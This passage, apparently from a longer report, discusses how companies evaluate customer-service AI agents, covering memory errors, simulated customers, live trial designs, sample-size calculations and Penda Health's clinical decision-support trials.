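When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents tended to produce a similar answer, whether or not the stored answer was right. Saving every attempt therefore made two of the agents clearly worse, while saving only correct attempts improved all three. Few companies could filter that strictly, because they would have to know the right answer to every case. Saving the attempts that another language model approved was an unreliable substitute, since it helped greatly with health records but lowered the driving score.

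In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied agents that write general rules based on past tasks. A wrong rule can lead an agent to act wrongly, and the agent may later infer the same rule from the record of that action, even if someone has deleted the original. In four comparisons, agents that discarded their rules after each task had success rates 3.3 to 28 percentage points higher than agents that kept them.

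That result doesn't show how much of the harm came from reusing old rules and how much from deriving them again. The researchers also traced rules back to earlier ones and found that, in most of the six settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves. They say this doesn't prove that the error was passed on.

Memory still helped on average. Across nine settings, the versions with permanent memory succeeded in 49% to 54% of tasks, compared with about 41% for a basic agent without it. But a higher average can include new failures. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent consistently completed without memory but failed with it, and traced 52% of these failures to a stored item the agent had followed.

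Letting the agent keep its own notes during a shadow run might expose some factual errors. But the notes would describe cases that human workers had handled, so they would contain few of the mistakes a live agent would record and later repeat.

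## Can simulated customers supply the missing reactions?

A company can also test its agent on simulated customers. A language model receives a description of a person and a problem, reads each message from the agent and writes the customer's reply. When the agent calls a tool, another program generates a simulated result. The agent can therefore finish its own plan, which it can never do in a shadow run, and the test doesn't affect real people or money.

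In the parcel case, the agent would refund the £40 at line 2, and a mock payment tool would report success. The simulated customer might thank the agent, ask for a replacement instead, or ask whether anyone had checked with the carrier. If the agent then reopened the order record, the mock tool would have to show the refund.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates customers with Snowglobe, a commercial simulator. Snowglobe works out how the agent's tools relate to one another from their definitions. It keeps no database, but gives each simulated customer a partial record and a plan for how that record should change during the conversation. The program that plays the customer also answers the agent's tool calls, in each tool's usual format, which helps keep the conversation and the tool results consistent. For example,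 a record that the agent looks up twice should not change unless something has happened in between.

OpenAI's coding replays also simulated tools, but they did not simulate the user's later messages. The ADWM world model learned its responses from recorded trajectories, but a simulated customer's replies come mostly from a language model's general knowledge of how people behave, so the test depends on how accurate that knowledge is.

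### What shadow records can add

Shadow records can make a simulation more realistic because they show how often each type of problem arises, how customers write and what the tools usually return. Snowglobe, for example, can extract common requests and writing styles from past conversations and reproduce them in similar proportions.

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much real records improve a simulated user's style. They used public ChatGPT conversations to build profiles of 7,275 people. Each profile had up to 15 instructions, such as repeating words for emphasis. A language model compared simulated conversations with the same person's real ones on five aspects. The profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without profiles. On the other four aspects, the average rose from about 7% to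 33%, so the simulated users still didn't match the real person most of the time.

Realistic customer styles made the agent's work slightly harder. On τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, success fell by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. The effect varied with the task type and the model playing the customer. With one model, success fell by 15.5 points on retail tasks but rose by 7.3 on airline tasks. In one failure, a customer who wanted compensation demanded a refund in capital letters, and the agent took this as a request to cancel. Hand-written instructions about emotion produced odder results. Given instructions to play an extremely distraught customer, one model wrote stage directions about sobbing, while another just said it was upset.

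Records cannot show how customers would respond to an action that no human took. A simulator can generate responses, but even with real replies added to its instructions, it may learn how customers write without learning what makes them object. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this on 1,777 real conversations in which an AI assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna, given the same conversations up to that point, objected 27.1% of the time in both cases. Adding examples of real replies brought its overall objection rate closer to that of real users, but it still objected about equally often to challenges and endorsements.

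Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 came closer. They responded to disagreement about as strongly as real users did, but objected far too often overall. The result is tentative because a language model labelled the objections, and one of two alternative labellers found almost no difference between Luna and real users in how they responded to disagreement. A company with shadow records can still use the method, because the records contain each customer's real next message. It can check whether its simulator responds realistically to what human workers did, but not to what only the agent would do.

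### People in place of the simulated customer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with people playing the same role. In τ-bench, a language model normally plays the customer. The researchers instead recruited 451 people, and collected three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in both cases.

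The User-Sim Index rates how closely each simulator matches people, from 0 to 100. It averages six scores, of which four compare behaviour, one compares the agent's success on tasks of different difficulty, and one compares ratings of the agent. For each behaviour, the score is twice the smaller rate divided by the sum of the human and simulator rates, times 100. For example, people were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

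| Behaviour | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Style: messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information: order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification: messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Reaction to errors: messages that suggest another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

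These differences usually make the agent's job easier. In one task, a person playing a customer who wanted to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when asked, had trouble identifying the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to a booking for a different trip.

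The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its completion rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. The four models trained specifically to imitate users or people produced lower rates, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

*ARGUS* (2026) reports more direct evidence of unearned success. With ordinary simulators, 48.1% to 60.6% of the agent's successes came in conversations where the simulated customer had broken its instructions, for instance by revealing information early or giving in when the agent struggled. Some of these successes might have happened even if the customer had followed its instructions.

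Simulated customers are also poor judges of service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by more than half the length of the scale. τ-bench's automatic score, which checks the final state of a database, also differed from people's judgments. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the score marked as failures. The success rates above therefore measure whether the agent made the expected changes to the database, not whether customers got what they wanted.

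More capable models did not reliably make better simulators. On the index, OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. With a prompt, based on the study's findings, to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration, GPT-5-mini's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did.

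The index is a rough measure. It counts words and phrases, and its score for reactions to errors includes messages that didn't follow an error. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal. The behavioural part of the index detected none of them. The test involved building apps and documents rather than customer service, but it suggests that a simulator could score high on the index and still be unfit for testing agents.

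### When simulated customers make tasks look harder

Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six success rates with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted the tasks with the same agent.

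With people in the United States, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. Averaged over all six levels of simulated success, its success rate was 45.2% with people and, by construction, 50% in simulation. These averages differed by only 5 points, but the typical gap at a single level was 15 points.

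Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks, because the researchers selected them after only five failed runs each. A task with a true success rate of 30.8% would fail all five runs about 16% of the time.

The agent's success rate also varied by dialect, which the average does not show. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 participants in that age group were AAVE speakers. A single simulated success rate would have been close to the actual rate for SAE speakers but far from the rate for AAVE speakers.

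Changing only the model that played the customer also changed the results. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A company that updated its simulator between two tests could mistake such a difference for an improvement in its agent.

Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated ones but only 24.5% of those with people. In conversations with people, the customer usually caused the failure, often by misunderstanding something or following the instructions only partly. A company that relies on simulated tests may therefore focus on the agent's errors and overlook the need to help confused customers.

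### Customers who lose interest

The people in both studies were playing a role, so neither study could show whether customers would give up on something they wanted. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen had a language model write the customer's next message at several points in a sample of these conversations, then compared each message with the real one.

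The simulated messages closely matched those of customers who eventually paid. Among customers who didn't, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, and 21.9% of the real messages showed the customer considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient reduced its enthusiasm on average, but mostly when it was simulating buyers, so the simulator still overstated the interest of non-buyers relative to buyers.

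*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) introduces a collection of shopping conversations for measuring how realistic simulated users are. According to Chen, simulated users there remained unrealistic even when told to quit if they became too annoyed.

A simulator can fail this test even if its writing is convincing. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), human judges could barely distinguish the best simulator's contact-centre conversations from real ones. A company that checks its simulator only by reading transcripts could miss that the simulated customers are too willing to continue.

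### Nubank's live tests

The strongest evidence for simulated customers comes from Nubank, which compared simulated results with live ones. It had run four live versions of its Card Delivery agent, which helps customers whose bank cards haven't arrived. Alcobaça and colleagues used 4,000 real conversations to set up the simulators and another 4,000 to test them. The Snowglobe simulator then produced 250 conversations with each version. A language model checked the real and simulated conversations for five types of failure, such as not verifying what the customer had said. The table shows the average failure rate, including for a simpler simulator that had similar information but did less planning.

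| Agent version | Live | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Its correlation with the live rates was 0.74, compared with −0.09 for the simpler simulator, which ranked the best version last. With only four versions, the 0.74 is very imprecise, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.99. A random ranking would place both the best and the worst version correctly one time in twelve.

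The simulated customers also wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and sent six messages instead of three. Seven domain experts, who saw only the text of 100 conversations, correctly identified 42 of the 50 real ones and 35 of the 50 simulated ones.

Nubank then used simulation to develop a broader agent, Card Management. Of five versions, the last had the fewest unnecessary transfers to human staff, at 16.0% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first. In a live test with customers assigned to either agent, the new agent's self-service rate, the share of sessions in which customers finish their business without asking for a human, was 4.90 percentage points higher than Card Delivery's. Customer satisfaction, measured by willingness to recommend the service, rose by 36.69 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

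The bank also tested 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations to find a replacement for the agent's language model. It chose a version of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and revised the instructions to fix a weakness it had found in simulation. In a second live test, the self-service rate rose by another 8.82 points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

These live tests show that Nubank's development process produced better agents, but they don't isolate the simulator's contribution. The first compared the new agent with a different, narrower one, and in the second, only the chosen model went live. Neither test included the candidates that the simulator had rejected, so nobody can tell how many of them, if any, would have done as well or better.

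Because the tools were mocks, the study also did not test how the bank's own systems behave, including delays, lasting changes to records and side effects of the agent's actions. Two of the paper's sixteen authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, and so have an interest in a favourable result. That interest matters most for the comparison with the simpler simulator, which the researchers built themselves.

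### Comparing versions or predicting results

Nubank's success is compatible with the poor realism in the other studies, because choosing between two versions of an agent requires less of a simulator than predicting how either will do live. Write L(v) for the live failure rate of version v, S(v) for its simulated rate, and e(v) for the simulator's error, so that S(v) = L(v) + e(v). The simulated difference between versions 1 and 3 is then

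S(1) − S(3) = [L(1) − L(3)] + [e(1) − e(3)]

As in OpenAI's replays, errors that affect both versions equally cancel out. The simulator ranks two versions in the wrong order only if its errors differ by more than the versions do, and in the opposite direction. At Nubank, this reversed the order of versions 1 and 3. Version 1 failed 4.5 points more often live, but the simulator underestimated its failures by 7.7 points and those of version 3 by only 2.5. Version 4 was so much better than version 2 that the simulator's errors didn't change their order. The size of the simulated gaps was less reliable than the order, since the simulator put versions 1 and 2 more than 22 points apart when the live gap was 3.

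Errors are more likely to cancel when the versions differ in things the agent does itself, such as transferring a customer unnecessarily or forgetting to check an address. Nubank mostly screened for failures of this type. The errors are less likely to cancel when the versions depend on different reactions from customers. In Chen's data, simulated customers were considering a purchase after a sales pitch 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. A version that pitched more often could therefore do better in simulation but worse with real customers. In the parcel case, a simulator might reliably show which version forgets to ask for the order number, but not whether customers would rather have an instant refund or a replacement.

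A more realistic simulator is also not always better at ranking agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators, and none was best both at ranking agents and at resembling real users. When they told a simulated user to favour one agent, the ranking changed, but none of the four existing sets of measures they tested detected the bias.

Comparing an agent with the human workers it would replace is harder, because the workers' results come from real customers and the agent's from simulated ones. The simulator's error affects only the agent's results, so it doesn't cancel out. If the simulator adds 14 points to the agent's success rate, as the simulators that inflated success rates most did in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, an agent that is 10 points worse than the workers would appear 4 points better.

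Snowglobe also runs each conversation separately, so a simulated customer can't come back with a second false claim after the first one succeeds, and 30 promises of a Friday delivery don't use up the depot's ten slots. To reproduce those effects, a company would have to simulate customers who remember past contacts and share a limited number of delivery slots. It would still have to guess how quickly real customers learn.

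## How much live exposure shows what a shadow run misses?

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns people to two versions of a service and compares the results. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, calls such tests correct by design when the subjects are people, but correct only by assumption when a language model answers for them. On data from Upworthy, a website that tested headlines on its readers, a model's raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Calibrating the responses against human results closed the gap, but a company needs live results to calibrate them.

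A company can limit how much its agent does live, and the type of limit determines which missing outcomes it observes.

| Live design | What it reveals | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handles a random share of whole cases | Where the agent's own course leads, including customers' replies and its recovery from mistakes | Effects of one case on another; slow learning, if the trial is short |
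| The agent takes over at a random step | The step at which its handling starts to cost or gain most | How it would have handled the earlier steps of that case |
| A human approves each action | Results of approved actions | Results of rejected actions |
| Whole regions or time periods switch to the agent | Queues, shared stock and changes in the cases that arrive | Effects that outlast a period or spread between regions |
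| The company randomises single decisions and records the probabilities | Results of one different action, and data for later off-policy estimates | Results of a long series of different actions |

### Whole cases

If the agent handles a random 5% of new cases from start to finish, customers reply to its messages, its refunds go through, and it must deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. The trial also records those mistakes, which DAgger needs for training.

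The company should count a case as the agent's even if a human finishes it. In the Taobao experiment, humans took over in 65% of the agent's chats. Leaving those chats out would have discarded most of the evidence and compared the agent's remaining chats with a harder mix of human chats.

The company must also decide whether to randomise conversations or customers. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes tests of software agents that assigned each new conversation to a version, so the same user could meet several versions. That works for comparing single conversations, but it makes it harder to see what a customer learns from using one version repeatedly. T-Tech's support desk and the bank Nubank assigned each customer to a version instead.

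*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a longer trial by a company that makes a sales agent. The trial covered 100 websites for 153 days, and each visitor stayed in the same group throughout. On the 20 sites with human chat, 30% of visitors got the human chat, 30% the company's agent, 30% another agent and 10% no agent. The comparison with humans included only visitors who first arrived when staff were on duty, because at other times the human group saw just a message form. The trial's sales results are less useful than its design, because the paper came out before the refund period included in its main measure had ended.

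### Taking over at a random step

A whole-case trial may show that the agent does worse than human workers without showing where it goes wrong. To find out, the company can have a human start each case and the agent take over at a step chosen at random before the case opens.

Write Vₖ for the average result when the agent takes over at step k. In a case with n steps, V₁ is the result of an agent that handles everything, and Vₙ₊₁ is the result of a human who handles everything. The gap between them is the sum of the differences between neighbouring takeover points:

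Vₙ₊₁ − V₁ = (Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ) + … + (V₃ − V₂) + (V₂ − V₁)

Suppose, using invented numbers for the parcel case, that 80% of customers are satisfied if a human handles all five lines, 79% if the agent takes over at line 3, and 71% if it takes over at line 2 or line 1. Eight of the nine lost points then come from letting the agent act at line 2, where it refunds the customer instead of tracing the parcel. Those eight points include the effect of how the agent treats the customer after its own refund, which a shadow run never shows. Telling 79% from 71% takes about 460 cases with the agent taking over at line 3 and another 460 with it taking over at line 2.

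Published versions of this idea mostly concern training. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which an expert starts each attempt and the learner finishes it, with the expert's part shrinking as the learner improves. A live trial could follow the same order, with the agent first taking over near the end of a case, where it has fewer chances to do harm.

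*VH-GPO* (2026) describes a training method that returns control to an agent at points along a teacher's solution and looks for the earliest point from which the agent can finish alone. Because one success could be luck, the method checks that point with new attempts. A company can't put a real customer back at the same point to repeat an attempt, so it has to average over many customers.

Random timing works better for testing than for training. *OpenMobile* (2026) rejects random switches between an expert and a learner as a way to find the learner's mistakes, because a disagreement between the two may be harmless. Its training method instead switches to the expert when a monitor detects that the learner has stopped making progress. In a trial, such a monitor would make the comparison unfair by selecting cases that were already going badly, as Taobao's software did with frustrated customers.

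A late takeover has some of the weaknesses of a reset, because the agent starts from a history written by a competent human. Customers may also notice the handover and dislike it, which would make the agent look worse than it is.

### Approval filters the evidence

At T-Tech, Borovkov and colleagues moved from logging to having workers approve the agent's important actions, such as sending a message or closing a chat. Approved actions took effect, so the company saw how customers responded to them. When workers rejected an action, they handled the case until the next important action and then returned it to the agent. The agent continued from a situation the worker had repaired, as it would after a reset in a shadow run.

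Approval shows the consequences only of actions that a human thought acceptable. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 refunds, workers approve 900, and 18 of those turn out to be wrong. The company sees an error rate of 2%. If 30 of the 100 rejected refunds would also have been wrong, the error rate without the workers' review would be 4.8%. Based on the approval log alone, that rate could be anywhere from 1.8%, if all the rejected refunds were fine, to 11.8%, if all were wrong. As with the refused loans, more data doesn't narrow that range.

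Having workers approve the agent's messages removes the most evidence where the workers and the agent disagree most. T-Tech's workers rejected about half of the agent's messages, so the company never learned how customers would have answered those. If workers approve messages without reading them, less evidence is lost, but customers are also less protected.

T-Tech then trained a second model to estimate whether a worker would accept an important action. The software carried out the action only if the action's score was high enough, and otherwise passed it to a worker. In a seven-day trial with about 15,500 customers per group, this system completed 45% of sessions without a worker. It cut workers' active time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds, with no significant change in how correctly cases were resolved.

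Another trial, with about 17,000 customers per group, tested dropping a mandatory human check at the end of each case. Workers' time fell from 188 to 150 seconds, again with no significant change in correctness. Randomly removing a check measures its effect directly, which a log of approvals cannot do. But the second model still filtered the agent's actions, so neither trial shows how the agent would perform without any filter.

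### Regions and time periods

An experiment can mislead when cases affect one another, as in Airbnb's fee test. If the agent gives away all of a depot's Friday delivery slots by noon, customers served by human workers also have to wait. The agent's harm then appears in both groups, so the trial understates it.

The company can instead switch the whole depot between the agent and human workers. DoorDash, a food delivery company, tests its algorithms this way. It assigns one version of an algorithm to each "time-region unit", which is one region during one period. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes such switching as one of the most common experimental designs in the technology sector.

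Effects can carry over from one period to the next. If the agent books all of Friday's slots on Monday, workers who take over on Tuesday have none left to book. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer periods to compare. Switching every week also can't show how false refund claims grow if word takes months to spread. To measure that growth, a company would have to leave some regions with the agent and others with human workers for months, and customers in different regions might still talk to each other.

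### Randomising single decisions

A company that wants to learn about one decision can randomise only that decision. For example, when a parcel worth less than £50 goes missing, software could tell the worker to refund the customer immediately in a random 5% of cases and leave the rest to normal practice. The software would record the 5% probability for every case.

The software picks these cases at random with a known probability of 5%, so the importance weight is exactly 1/0.05, or 20, and hidden confounding can't distort the comparison. Out of 10,000 such cases, about 500 would get the random refund. If 75% of those customers were satisfied, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

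After the trial, an analyst can reweight the recorded cases to estimate the results of a later version of the agent, such as one that would refund only some types of customer. A live agent can also generate such data by choosing at random between two acceptable actions and logging the probability of each, but this doesn't show the results of actions the company never allows.

Long sequences are still a problem. If a company gives the alternative action a 5% chance at each of three decisions, only about one case in 8,000 will contain all three alternatives. Even chances would raise that to one in eight, but many more customers would get an untested action.

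### How many cases a trial needs

Some failures are so serious that the company mainly wants to know they are rare. If a failure has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p. So if no failures occur in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no failures, or about 4,700 cases if one failure occurs.

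For a comparison with human workers, the number depends on the size of the difference. With equal groups, success rates p₁ and p₂, a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| What the trial should establish | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1 in 100, with none seen | 300 with the agent |
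| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000, with none seen | 3,000 with the agent |
| Failure rate below 1 in 10,000, with none seen | 30,000 with the agent |
| A fall in success from 80% to 70% | 290 in each group |
| A fall in success from 80% to 77% | 2,900 in each group |
| A fall in success from 80% to 79% | 25,600 in each group |

An uneven split exposes fewer customers to the agent. If the agent handles 5% of cases, detecting the fall from 80% to 77% takes about 1,620 agent cases and 30,700 human ones. A team with 10,000 cases a week would need a little over three weeks to collect them.

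Missing ratings increase the number of cases needed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba in which 5,940 customer-service workers, roughly half of whom had an AI assistant, handled about 2.56 million chats. Customers rated only about 15% of the chats. At that rate, a company would need about 19,000 cases per group to get 2,900 ratings, and the customers who give ratings may not be typical.

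Cases also provide less information if they resemble one another because they share a worker, depot or week. If each group has m cases and the correlation between two cases in the same group is ρ, the number of cases needed grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, twelve depots over four weeks might produce 48 depot-weeks with 1,000 cases each. With a correlation of only 0.01, those 48,000 cases would provide about as much information as 4,400 independent ones.

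When customers learn slowly, a trial has to run longer, and adding more cases won't make up for a short one. The borrowers who dealt with AI debt collectors were still more likely to pay late a year afterwards, which a week-long trial would have missed even with a million borrowers. Alibaba ran its experiment for four weeks and gave the assistant to all workers the day after it finished, which ended the comparison. A company that wants to measure what customers learn has to keep some of them with human workers for months after it launches the agent.

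### A trial with live and silent groups

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that ran the same AI live and in shadow at the same time. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test a tool called AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The tool uses the language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. The clinician makes every decision, so the trial tested advice to professionals rather than an agent acting alone.

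Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the alerts. For the others, the tool still called the model and logged its responses in the background, but showed no alerts. The analysis covered 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with alerts and 18,990 visits to 49 without.

The silent group showed how often clinicians dealt with a problem without being warned. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then improved the tool's reliability, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the group with alerts and stayed at about 40% in the silent group. A shadow run alone would have recorded the 40% but could not have predicted the weak initial response or the later improvement.

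Clinicians also learned from the alerts. Among those who could see them, the share of visits in which the tool's first check of any part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with alerts, compared with 13.0 without.

Independent doctors, who didn't know which group a visit came from, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period, which began after a month of familiarisation, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with alerts. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients in follow-up calls eight days after their visits. In those calls, 3.8% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the silent group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

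The launch also exposed a fault that earlier testing had missed. As more clinicians used the tool at once, its responses slowed and arrived too late to help. Penda found this by watching clinicians at work, then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a follow-up trial at 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. This time the tool was off for the control group, so the researchers couldn't compare alerts between the groups. They measured treatment failure within 14 days, such as an emergency referral or a return visit for unresolved symptoms. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval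 ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

Experts again gave higher ratings to the notes, including the treatment plans, in the group with the tool. A company that judges an agent by reviewers' opinions of its proposals can expect the same problem, because better ratings may bring no measurable improvement for customers. The trial was also too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Detecting modest changes in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

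### Online experiments in 2026

Software for online experiments with agents is becoming a standard product. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog has added a feature for comparing agent versions on live traffic.

*From traces to experiments*, by Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva, describes the procedure that Datadog recommends. A team first tests a change on recorded cases and takes it live only if it passes. Before the live test, the team chooses a measure of success, a decision rule and guardrails, which are measures such as cost, delay or error rate that must not get worse. It then splits the traffic between versions, keeps each user on the same version, and runs the test until it meets a stopping rule fixed in advance. The procedure doesn't include recording the probability of each action the agent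 takes, so the data would be of limited use for off-policy estimates.

Setting the stopping rule in advance matters because results fluctuate during a trial. If a team tests for significance at the usual 5% level five times and stops at the first significant result, its chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist rises to about 14%.

Virani and colleagues also suggest using past experiments to see which offline scores predicted live results. Before a live test, a company can check the assignment software by having it divide customers into two groups and treating both the same. Tannenbaum reports that 98 of 100 websites passed this check.

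### Harm to the people in the trial

The main objection to live trials is that they expose people to the failures the company is worried about. A customer who needs a replacement by Friday is worse off if a faulty agent sends a refund instead, even if the company learns from the mistake. Many customers also don't know they are part of an experiment.

A company can reduce the risk by starting with actions it can undo. Borovkov and colleagues automated routine steps, such as moving between screens, and kept human approval for high-risk actions, such as irreversible account changes. This protects customers, but success with reversible actions is weak evidence that the agent can handle irreversible ones, because it may be succeeding by correcting its own mistakes.

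Spending limits cap financial losses. If the agent can refund no more than £400 a day, a two-week trial can lose at most £5,600 in refunds. But the limit changes what the trial measures. Once the agent has spent its £400, later customers get a different service, and people who would exploit easy refunds have less to gain.

A stopping rule limits the number of failures. If the company stops at the third wrongful refund, the trial will last about 300 cases on average when 1 in 100 cases ends in a wrongful refund, and about 3,000 when 1 in 1,000 does. Similarly, T-Tech's software turns off automation for a type of issue if its results cross a set limit, such as too many rejected closures, and sends important actions back to workers for approval. In the second Penda trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping.

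Such rules work only for harm that the company notices quickly. The company may never discover a false refund claim, and a customer who leaves without complaining after a bad conversation triggers no alarm.

If the company skips a live trial and launches the agent for everyone based on a shadow run, it exposes all its customers to the risk, with no group served by people for comparison. Keeping the agent silent also carries risk. In the first Penda trial, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the silent tool had logged several red alerts. Korom and colleagues say the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them.

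These arguments are weakest for failures that are very rare and very serious. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 live cases without a failure, and each of those cases could cause the harm.
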